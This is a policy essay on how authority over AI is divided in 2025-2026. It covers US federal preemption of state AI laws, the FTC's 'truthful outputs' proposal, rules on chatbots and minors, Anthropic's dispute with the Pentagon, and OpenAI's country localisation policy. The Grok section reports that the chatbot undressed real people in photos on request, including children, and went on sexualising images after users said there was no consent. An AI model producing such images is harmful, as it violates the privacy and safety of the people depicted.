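In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. As Bullock explains in *AI Federalism* (2025), it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually all rules that singled out AI, and it contained no federal rules to replace them. Supporters shortened it to five years and tied it to broadband funding, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

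In December 2025, President Trump tried another approach with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" state laws and make the states that had them ineligible for some broadband money.

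The White House followed in March 2026 with a four-page framework, asking Congress to override state laws that put "undue burdens" on AI. According to the law and policy website Just Security, the framework offered the states remarkably little in return.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. A revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).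 In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the new bill would still preempt state safeguards.

As of December 2026, the United States still has no national standard for AI. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase those laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

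### The claim about "truthful outputs"

Most of the executive order is about cost and competition, but one passage concerns the content of AI outputs. Trump argued that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to "produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

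The FTC proposed its answer in July 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the reasoning in its analysis, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026).

1. AI companies have led people to expect the most accurate answer the system can give.
2. A state makes developers liable if their system's output leads to discrimination, for example in hiring.
3. A developer lowers that risk by adjusting the output, and doesn't tell users.
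4. Users now get something other than what they expect, and the FTC Act prohibits deceiving them in this way.
5. A state law that requires companies to deceive people conflicts with the FTC Act, so the federal law prevails.

The third step is the weak one, because a developer could tell its users about the adjustments. The FTC accepts that a notice can prevent deception if it is prominent and people keep seeing it. Steptoe, another law firm, thinks developers could obey both the FTC Act and Colorado's law by giving such a notice. If so, Colorado doesn't require anyone to deceive. The FTC might still argue that the state law obstructs the federal one, since the adjustments may be hard to explain in full.

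Colorado had also already repealed its original rules, as Sequeira reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), though the FTC thought the revised law raised similar concerns.

It is also disputed whether correcting for bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* calls the FTC's claim false and cites more than a decade of research on AI systems. A hiring model shows how either side could be right. Suppose 30 out of 50 female applicants would do a job well, but managers gave good ratings to only 20 out of 50 similar women in the past. A model trained on those ratings will recommend about 20 of the applicants. Raising the number to 30 makes the model match its training data less closely but predict the women's performance more accurately. If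 the managers were right and only 20 would do well, the same adjustment adds ten false predictions.

Researchers can sometimes find out which of these is happening. This is harder for a lender, because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. And if a system does have to give up some accuracy to treat groups equally, evidence can't settle what to do.

Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". This objection also applies to Colorado if Colorado does what Trump accuses it of. But the FTC wants to take the decision away from the states, so under subsidiarity it has to show that it would judge accuracy better than they do. Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that the FTC's proposal doesn't clearly define "accuracy".

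### Chatbots and minors

State rules on chatbots and minors also change what a model says. If the fifteen-year-old asks for a fact she could use to hurt herself, a chatbot with no safeguards might answer truthfully, while one that follows the kind of protocol California requires would refuse and perhaps offer a crisis line. Read literally, the order's phrase about laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" covers California's rule as well as Colorado's.

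The FTC's theory doesn't reach that far, because a chatbot that openly refuses to answer deceives nobody. A rule that a chatbot must tell children it isn't human would even make its output more truthful. So the theory is strongest against hidden changes to factual answers and barely applies to refusals, warnings and crisis numbers.

Trump's order tells the president's advisers not to propose preempting state child safety laws when they draft legislation for Congress. This protection is limited, because the sections on lawsuits and on the list of onerous laws contain no such exception in the Federal Register text.

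The exception for child safety laws weakens the rest of Trump's argument. A companion chatbot crosses state lines as easily as a hiring tool, and fifty different rules on self-harm would be as much of a patchwork as fifty rules on discrimination. If states were the wrong level of government to regulate AI, they shouldn't make child safety rules for it either. The administration keeps those laws because it ranks protecting children above preventing algorithmic discrimination. Many people would agree with that ranking, but it is not a judgment about which level of government should regulate AI.

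The June draft distinguished between developing a model and deploying it, and would have left states in control of deployment, which seems to cover most chatbot rules. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the distinction is less clear when a chatbot law requires changes to how a company trains, tests or designs a model before release. Connecticut's duty to detect signs of self-harm, for example, regulates deployment if an operator can meet it with a filter that runs alongside the chatbot. But if detection works well only when the developer trains the model for it, a court might treat the duty as a regulation of development. States could then still regulate settings and school apps but not training, where a change reaches the most people.

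The March framework divides state and federal authority differently but has a similar problem. It would let states keep "generally applicable" laws, including laws that protect children. A law about companion chatbots applies only to AI, but the duty behind it, not to endanger children, applies to everyone. Just Security notes that the framework doesn't specify whether the law's scope or the underlying duty determines if the law is "generally applicable". Just Security also notes that AI developers facing lawsuits over suicides have argued that general law doesn't cover them either, because a chatbot is a service rather than a product and they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy.

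### The case for the states

Taylor Black, who directs an AI institute at the Catholic University of America and also works for Microsoft, invokes subsidiarity by name in this dispute. In *Trump’s order and Pope Leo’s vision for regulating AI*, an interview for the Catholic news service OSV News, Heatherington asked him what would happen if states could not regulate and enforce locally. Black replied that matters belong with "the smallest competent authority", and that state attorneys general have shown their competence. He said they have led efforts to protect children online, can move quickly, and know the local schools, parents and police.

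Taylor Black wants any national framework to include three things that closely match the parts of subsidiarity. Federal money for state enforcement would fulfil the duty to help lower bodies. Letting state attorneys general act without waiting for Washington would preserve the presumption in favour of lower bodies. A clause that returns authority to the states if federal enforcement proves inadequate would apply the escalation test in reverse, which versions of the principle rarely provide for.

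This argument is strong, but it is mostly about enforcement. It supports letting Connecticut's attorney general bring cases, but it doesn't show that Connecticut's legislature should write the rule. Congress could write one rule and let every state enforce it. The June draft did something like this for its own safety standards, which state attorneys general could have asked a court to enforce.

The argument from experiment does support letting states set different rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report, describes states as "laboratories of democracy" trying a variety of approaches. Congress may be paying attention, since the Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely tracked laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. But the Illinois bill was still waiting for the governor's signature, so Congress was borrowing its wording before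 the state had tried the rules.

To learn whether Connecticut's detection rule prevents self-harm, researchers would compare teenagers there with teenagers in states that have no such rule. If developers respond to the rule by changing the chatbot everywhere, the researchers have no comparison group. States can therefore learn from each other's chatbot rules only where companies treat residents of different states differently, which costs the companies money.

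### The case for a federal rule

The best argument for federal rules follows the logic of subsidiarity, though supporters don't usually mention the principle and Trump's order never does. Suppose a developer follows California's rule in every state because doing so is cheaper. A teenager in Ohio then gets a chatbot designed to satisfy California's legislature, which her parents can't vote for, though they can vote for Congress. If closeness means representing the people who live with a decision, Congress is closer to them than California's legislature is. It is also the smallest legislature that represents everyone the rule affects. Trump makes a narrower legal version of this complaint when he argues that some states "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

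Ohio's parents have less to complain about than if California had legislated for Ohio, because the company made the choice and Ohio remains free to pass its own rule. Some of them may like the result. Still, most defenders of local authority are not arguing for a country in which the largest state usually sets the rule for everyone.

The other main argument is cost. Trump maintains that fifty regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Congressman Scott Peters, a Democrat, also prefers uniform standards to a fifty-state patchwork, according to a statement on a page from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Taylor Black concedes the point and says he has seen the costs firsthand. But Bullock judged in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden developers, so worries about overregulation were still speculative.

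The cost of variation depends less on the number of states than on the number of incompatible rules. Suppose 40 companies offer chatbots to teenagers, and each extra version of a chatbot costs a company $200,000 a year. With fifty incompatible rules, every company needs 49 extra versions, at a total cost of $392 million a year. If states copy one another until only five different rules remain, the total falls to $32 million. To justify these costs, a state's residents would have to gain an average of about $7.8 million a year from having their own rule in the first case, and $640,000 in the second.

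If companies can satisfy all the rules with a single strict version, they avoid duplicated work, but the strictest state then sets the rule for the whole country. The more they build separate versions, the more work they duplicate and the less that state governs the rest. The two federal arguments therefore weaken each other when people apply them to the same rule.

The March framework added the broader claim, quoted by Biometric Update, that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and that states should therefore not regulate it. Bullock partly agrees, and thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of the most advanced models. Just Security replies that the interstate nature of AI development gives Congress a reason to regulate it, but not a reason to stop states from doing so when Congress hasn't.

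The framework's "undue burden" standard is harder to defend as an escalation test. Courts already use that phrase when they review state laws that affect trade between states, but they weigh the burden against the law's local benefits. According to Just Security, the White House standard leaves out that weighing. Suppose a state's chatbot rule costs companies $2 million a year and prevents $10 million in harm. A court would consider both numbers under the older doctrine, but only the $2 million under the White House standard. Congress would then have displaced the rule without anyone asking whether the state was doing its job well.

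### A federal floor

Several critics of the June draft would rather Congress set a minimum and let states add to it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts". Steinhauser's test is more permissive, since a federal law could displace a lot of state law and still meet the test if it protected people equally well.

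A federal floor that states can add to has clear advantages in polycentric terms. If Congress required every companion chatbot to detect talk of self-harm and offer a crisis line, teenagers in states without their own law would have some protection. Connecticut could also require developers to publish how often detection fails, and developers could obey both sets of rules. Its attorney general could act if federal officials didn't.

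A floor doesn't help with conflicting rules on alerts to parents, and it doesn't help with "truthful outputs" either. If a hiring model can't be both as accurate as the FTC wants and as even-handed as Colorado wants, neither demand adds to the other. Disclosure is more promising for truthful outputs, because it leaves the state's rule in place and tells users what they are getting.

Congress could also divide authority over AI with the states piece by piece, as problems arise. Bullock favours this approach because it is how the country came to regulate earlier technologies. Cities were the main regulators of electric power at first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935 Congress took charge of interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Bullock argues that nobody could have drawn that line five or ten years after the technology appeared.

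That history looks a lot like the mutual adjustment that polycentric theorists admire. Bullock concedes that early rules can become hard to undo, which is a reason for Congress to step in sooner. The comparison may also be too reassuring, because dividing authority over electricity took half a century, and a chatbot's design can change several times a year.

Many authorities now govern AI in the United States, but they do little to adjust to one another. Under the FTC's proposal, a company that quietly changes its model to comply with Colorado's law can't use that law as a defence, while a company that doesn't change its model risks liability in Colorado. The administration has asserted federal supremacy without a federal AI statute, which gives companies one more set of demands to reconcile.

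### Which premises evidence could settle

| Argument | What decides it | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| State officials protect children better | Who finds harm sooner and acts on it | Mostly, by comparing state and federal cases |
| States learn by trying different rules | Whether companies treat states differently, and whether anyone measures the results | Yes |
| Variation costs too much | How many versions companies build, and how much cost is acceptable | The number of versions, but not how much is too much |
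| One state ends up governing the rest | Whether companies use one version everywhere, and who has a claim to decide | Only what companies do |
| State rules make AI less truthful | Whether they reduce accuracy, and whether accuracy ranks above equal treatment | Sometimes the effect on accuracy, never the ranking |
| America has to win the AI race | How much state rules slow companies down, and whether speed ranks above a state's other aims | Perhaps the delay, but not the ranking |

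Trump's order relies heavily on the last argument. It makes it federal policy to enhance the country's "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Anyone who accepts this aim has already decided which level should act, as with the European Commission's aim of uniform rules. A governor who put the safety of the state's children first could accept every fact in the order and still refuse to defer to the federal government.

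### What the principles rule out

Subsidiarity does rule out the 2025 moratorium. Every escalation test applies when a higher body would take over a task, and Congress was not proposing to do the states' work itself. The moratorium would have stopped nearly all AI-specific state regulation, from rules on chatbots to rules on discrimination, without anyone showing that the states were failing at each of these tasks.

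A reasonable objection is that Congress may leave a gap in regulation on purpose. In 1978 it stopped states from regulating airlines' fares and routes, and also reduced federal regulation of them, because it expected competition to serve passengers better. Bullock accepts this but points out that Congress had decades of experience with air travel and displaced a narrow, familiar kind of rule, while leaving most state laws about aircraft in place. Subsidiarity therefore allows Congress to conclude that nobody should regulate a particular thing, but not to skip the reasoning and cover a whole technology at once.

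By the same standard, the March framework fails wherever it would displace state rules without addressing the same problem. According to Just Security, its federal duties for developers covered only child safety, mainly age checks and sexualised content. A federal age check is no substitute for a state rule on self-harm. Steinhauser's demand for equal protection and Bullock's advice to match the scope of preemption to that of federal policy would both prevent such gaps.

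The principle also counts against the view that states should keep their AI rules whatever happens elsewhere. If one state shielded its developers from liability for models that endangered people in the other forty-nine, those states could not deal with the danger on their own, so action by Congress would meet even a strict escalation test.

That still allows most of the serious proposals: a federal floor, a federal rule that states enforce, narrow preemption with a federal rule on the same subject, and state rules alone until Congress has something better. LawAI, the institute that republished Bullock's essay, thought Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but called a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers an excellent first step. Opponents of any preemption would disagree, and both sides could cite subsidiarity. Polycentric reasoning favours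 whichever option keeps a second authority able to act, but drafters could write any of the four to do that.

The three-year limit in the June draft would at least have made Congress reconsider. But Congress would have had little evidence, because for those three years no state could have enforced a rule on model development to compare with the federal one.

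## Disputes between companies, governments and communities

There is no agreement on which party to a dispute is more local when neither is part of the other, as with Indonesia and an American social media company, or the Pentagon and a company that won't sell it what it wants. Ohio, by contrast, is agreed to be more local than the United States because it is part of it. In 2026 governments clashed with AI companies over sexualised images and over military uses of AI. OpenAI also published a policy on adapting its chatbot to a single country, which raises the question of what happens to people there who reject their country's norms.

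### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also runs inside X, Musk's social media platform. Around the start of 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress them, and Grok would post the result. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

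On 9 January Grok told users that only paying subscribers could use its image tools, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). This satisfied few governments. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after, the first countries to do so, as Berry reported in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026). French ministers referred images to prosecutors, and Italy's data protection authority warned that making such images could be a crime, according to Carrier Management (2026). Other authorities opened investigations.

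| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Power or law | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocking access | Both restored access after X promised safeguards |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | No finding on illegal images |
| Mid-January | California's attorney general | State laws on decency and child sexual abuse material | X restricted Grok shortly after the investigation began |
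| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | No outcome |
| 3 February | UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law | An investigation of both X and xAI |
| 2 December | European Union | New ban in the AI Act | Too early to judge |

X announced its main changes on 14 January, in a statement that DW quotes. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also said it would use geoblocking to stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

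The next day, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures through an edit button. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear. X's statement also didn't mention the standalone Grok service. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users told it they had not consented.

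Several parties had a claim to decide what Grok could do: X and xAI, the users who typed the requests, the people in the photos, national governments, the EU, and perhaps an international body. Subsidiarity seems to favour the person in the photo. Nobody is more directly affected, and an adult is capable of deciding whether she wants strangers to undress her in an image. (For a child, the law throughout the UK and the EU rightly treats consent as irrelevant.) This rules out leaving the decision to X and its users. The EU's new ban and a British offence in force since 6 February follow the same reasoning, because for adults both depend on consent. But anyone who believes in consent could reach that conclusion without a theory about levels of authority.

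Subsidiarity helps less in deciding who should enforce her choice. Indonesia could stop people in Indonesia from using Grok, but it couldn't stop somebody in a more permissive country from using it to undress an Indonesian woman in a photo. Geoblocking wouldn't protect her, because it depends on where the user is, not where she lives. If authority should move up when a lower level can't do the job, it should move here to a body that can act everywhere. NYU Stern uses the case to argue for international regulation of AI. In January, though, no international regulator existed, and only the company that had allowed the images could stop Grok from making them everywhere.

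Leo XIV's encyclical holds that companies like X are the highest level under subsidiarity. If so, governments had strong reason to restrain X, but that doesn't determine whether X should have applied the strictest national rule worldwide.

Polycentric theory describes the case better, since many authorities acted and none was in charge. Regulators have a network for sharing their experience, but Tech Policy Press' *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* describes it as a forum for coordination, not enforcement. Ofcom told the publication that national frameworks and limits on sharing information affect how members cooperate. The theory doesn't settle which authority's norms should prevail, but the case offers some evidence on whether overlapping authorities back each other up.

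### Whether overlap gave backup or delay

Overlapping authority provided backup in the first two weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia acted before Ofcom opened its investigation and more than two weeks before the European Commission opened its own. By 14 January, X faced two national blocks and investigations by Britain and California. A single world regulator might have moved as fast, but if it had been as slow as the Commission, people would have had no official protection for most of January.

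We can't tell which of these actions led X to make the changes. Andrews notes in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* that they came shortly after California's attorney general opened an investigation. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reports that Kendall, the British technology minister, credited the Online Safety Act. Public outrage and worried advertisers could also explain the timing. The geoblocking is better evidence that law mattered, because a company responding only to outrage would have had little reason to treat countries differently based on what their laws prohibit.

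The UK also shows how a second regulator can partly fill a gap. As Ofcom (2026) explains, the Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate images that people made with Grok and shared on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The Information Commissioner's Office could investigate both X and xAI, including how xAI developed Grok and whether it had safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. But because it enforces data protection law, it has to ask whether a company misused someone's data, not whether the company let users make illegal images.

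The formal investigations have been slow. Kendall said that Ofcom's investigation "must not take months and months", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. Nine months later, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) recorded no finding on illegal content. It did record that Ofcom had prompted X to close a gap in its age checks for pornography, but noted that this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

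The European Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle's research suggests that this should be fairly easy to establish. X had submitted three annual risk reports, and none mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Yet on 3 December Vergnolle still described the outcome as yet to come.

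Overlap between regulators doesn't seem to have caused these delays. Ofcom and the Commission ran separate cases, and neither had to wait for the other. Ofcom must publish provisional findings and let X respond before it decides, which takes time however many regulators there are. Inside the EU, the early delay came from concentrating authority in the Commission. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026), Germany's media minister called on the Commission to take legal steps, and Ireland's regulator was discussing the reports with it. But the Commission opened its case two weeks after Ofcom did.

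The US government pushed in the opposite direction. According to Lawfare, the State Department threatened the UK over its response, warning that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech". Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on the EU to enforce its law less. Polycentric theorists hope that authorities will adjust to each other by learning and bargaining, but a weaker authority can also adjust because it fears a stronger one.

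The Grok case was unusually favourable to overlapping regulators. Grok posted its images in public, so officials could easily see them. Sexual images of children are illegal in nearly every country, and politicians could expect credit for acting. None of these conditions applies to a chatbot's private conversation with a teenager about self-harm, so regulators could much more easily miss it or wait for each other to investigate.

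### What made X change Grok

X had technical control of Grok and so decided what it would do, while governments could only discourage some of the company's choices. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X committed in writing to comply with Indonesian law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access*. Indonesian officials reserved the right to suspend Grok again, as RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports. Malaysia had already accepted similar promises.

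National laws gave X a reason to restrict Grok, but the company had to decide for itself where the images were illegal, and that decision determined which users lost the feature. In the UK, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime in January, but creating one became a crime only on 6 February. Until then, a company that geoblocks according to local law could reasonably have been unsure how to treat the UK.

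The EU's new ban should make the rule clearer by prohibiting AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. But national authorities have to help enforce it, and 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). A person in Belgium can therefore have the same right as a person in Spain but a much weaker regulator to enforce it.

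### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", even in its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk.

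There were two designations, each under a different statute. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it challenged one in a federal court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Hickey (2026) notes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges under the second statute go directly to that appeals court.

| | California case | Washington case |
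|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Spring 2026 | A judge provisionally blocked the designation on 26 March | Three judges refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | In August the court found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech | On 25 September the judges upheld it by 2 to 1 |
| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

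Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The two main rulings conflict less than they appear to. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that, before the September ruling, the government told the appeals court that the designations were distinct actions. If so, judges can strike down one and uphold the other. In practice this favours the Pentagon, because one surviving designation is enough to keep Claude off defence contracts. Defenders of overlapping authority usually want it to give citizens a backup, but here the second statute gave one to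 the Pentagon.

Authority here could rest with Anthropic, the Pentagon, the courts or Congress, which could write limits on surveillance and weapons into law. The people with the most at stake are those the military might watch or attack, and they have very unequal representation. Only Americans can vote for members of Congress, and Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects only Americans, though the limit on autonomous weapons might help foreigners.

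### Whether a company is an association or a power

Anthropic has a respectable claim to be a private association that the state should leave alone, because it knows its models better than its customers do, including how often they make mistakes, and nobody has to buy them. On Da Silva's approach, the government would have to show that Anthropic was failing in its purpose or that national security outweighed its claim.

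However, a company's right to decide what it sells doesn't entitle it to decide how a country fights. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but not Anthropic's directors. If the military came to depend on Claude, Anthropic's policy would affect decisions about war, and the Pentagon could reasonably object that nobody had elected the company to make them.

According to the Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer analysis, a majority of the Washington judges accepted a version of this argument, agreeing that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But any company that updates or hosts its own model has the same ability, so the argument would also apply to a company that accepted every military use, unless the government could show that Anthropic was more likely to interfere. Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses is some evidence of that, but refusing a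 use openly during negotiations is very different from disabling a system during a battle.

Whether Anthropic is an association or a power therefore seems to depend on what it does. When it declines to sell Claude for autonomous weapons, it acts as an association, and the government can look for another supplier. If it secretly changed a model that soldiers relied on, it would exercise power over people who had no chance to object, and the state should be able to stop it. Subsidiarity can treat these actions differently, but only if people apply it to particular decisions instead of using it to rank whole organisations.

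Applied that way, subsidiarity does rule out some actions. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that the defence secretary had a legal obligation to seek less intrusive measures, and that the government could, in the article's words, "just not buy it" if Claude didn't meet its needs. That is close to a test that permits escalation only when it is necessary. If declining to buy Claude would protect the military, punishing Anthropic fails the test.

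The Pentagon can partly answer this by saying that contractors could build Claude into systems they sell to the military, which would then depend on it anyway. That might justify keeping Claude out of some defence contracts, but it can't justify barring every civilian agency from using it, because a tax office that summarises letters with Claude does not put soldiers in danger. Yet the Trump administration had planned to cut all ties with Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

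The government's treatment of Grok makes the broader ban look still less necessary. Lawfare reports that federal agencies kept using Grok after it had produced sexualised images, even though experts had warned the White House that its protections were below industry norms. This suggests that officials weren't applying one standard of risk to all AI companies. It doesn't prove that the Pentagon had a hidden motive, because its concern about military control is a different one.

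Polycentric theory gives a reason to value Anthropic's refusal, whether or not its particular limits are right. If the Pentagon, Congress and the courts all failed to prevent mass surveillance, a company that refused to supply the tools might still slow it down. This protection is weak, though, because the Pentagon needs only one capable developer to agree. The theory also gives a reason to value the government's ability to act when a company is dangerous, so it supports both sides' wish to keep some power to refuse.

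### What decided the dispute

Law and purchasing power have decided the dispute so far. In April the Washington judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, and left the designation in place. The California court focused on speech. Neither court had to decide which party was more local, because the constitutional rule against retaliation and the statutes on military supply applied whether Anthropic was an association or a power.

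Neither case was about forcing Anthropic to change Claude. Anthropic could keep its limits because it had technical control of the model, and the Pentagon could use its purchasing power to make those limits costly. Congress could end part of the dispute by banning the two uses, which would then no longer be among the "lawful purposes" for which the Pentagon wanted Claude. It could also require suppliers to accept any lawful use. Either law would be a decision about weapons and surveillance as much as about who should hold authority over AI.

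### A chatbot for one country

A country might also want a chatbot that follows its own norms. Only a few countries can build the most advanced models, so the rest have to adapt someone else's. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot in Estonia, where the company is adapting a student version of ChatGPT to the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI is exploring similar projects with other countries.

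OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's own rules come before those of businesses that build on its models, and these come before the wishes of users. OpenAI's localisation policy uses the same document to limit what a government can change:

- In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, local versions may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts.
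- If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. Answers must also identify anything that OpenAI has added.
- Users of these products must have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.
- In every product, including those that governments and businesses build, OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for large-scale manipulation or exclusion, or to erode participation in civic life.

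These limits are stricter than a promise to obey local law. If the fifteen-year-old's government considered self-harm too shameful to discuss, it could ask for a gentler tone, but it presumably couldn't have ChatGPT hide how to get help.

The promises about balance and disclosure apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. If a government built its own chatbot on OpenAI's model, the ban on persecution would still apply, but the promise to mark each omission would not, so citizens using the chatbot might never learn that something was missing.

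OpenAI, the government, schools, families, groups within the country and the individual user could each claim authority over the chatbot. OpenAI serves the whole world and the others are all more local, so nearly everyone who wants to control the chatbot can cite subsidiarity against the company. But for a private conversation that affects nobody else, the most local unit is the adult having it.

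Subsidiarity's duty to help smaller bodies is more useful here. A country that can't afford to train an advanced model gains a real choice when a company helps it adapt one, and a small language community may gain even more. But the company also sets the conditions for its help, so Estonia has less authority over its chatbot than a school has over a classifier it can download and run with its own policy.

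### Dissenters inside the country

Members of a community don't all share the same norms, so when OpenAI adapts a chatbot to a country, somebody has to decide which norms count as the country's. OpenAI works mainly with governments on this, and its policy gives no role to opposition parties or to religious and linguistic minorities. Estonia, for example, has a large Russian-speaking minority, whose families may not all agree with the national curriculum. Using that curriculum in a school chatbot is a modest step in a democracy where these families can vote, but the same arrangement would be far more dangerous where the government jails its critics.

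Moving decisions to smaller units doesn't remove this problem. Suppose that in a country of 10 million adults, 6 million want a chatbot that avoids jokes about religion and 4 million want one that allows them. A single national setting that avoids the jokes disappoints 4 million people. Suppose the country is then divided into two regions of 5 million adults each. In the north, 4 million want the jokes avoided and 1 million want them allowed. In the south, 2 million want them avoided and 3 million want them allowed. If each region follows its majority, 3 million people are still disappointed, 1 million in the north and 2 million in the south.

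Deciding locally reduces the number of disappointed people from 4 million to 3 million. It helps one minority but creates another, because 2 million of those 3 million are southerners who had the chatbot they wanted under the national rule. If every adult chose a personal setting, nobody would have to be disappointed unless they objected to what their neighbours read in private.

Subsidiarity therefore gives a definite answer for one kind of decision. If a chatbot's answer affects only the adult who asked for it, and that adult can choose a setting, the government should need a strong reason to choose for them. National culture is probably not a strong enough reason, because people who value it can select the national version. This doesn't apply to instructions for weapons or images of other people, which affect people besides the user. It also gives little guidance on children. The fifteen-year-old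 may disagree with her parents as much as with her government, and a setting that her parents control doesn't protect her.

Under polycentric theory, dissenters can instead hope that OpenAI and the government will restrain each other. OpenAI might refuse a government demand to hide election news, and the government might stop OpenAI from exploiting users. But this protects dissenters only when the two disagree. If OpenAI wants access to the market and the government wants a compliant chatbot, both can gain from a deal that harms dissenters. A rival chatbot, an independent court or a minority body with a right to object would make such a deal harder, but only if the government tolerates them.

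Another reason OpenAI is an uncomfortable protector of minorities is that it has said it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", yet its red lines sometimes require it to. A government might describe a ban on discussing homosexuality as child protection, while a gay teenager might experience it as exclusion. OpenAI would have to decide whether the ban counts as a legal requirement, which ChatGPT may follow if it indicates what it leaves out, or as the kind of exclusion the company has promised not to allow. The local version of ChatGPT might also withhold information that the teenager needs to stay safe, and OpenAI would have to decide whether that information was "safety-critical".

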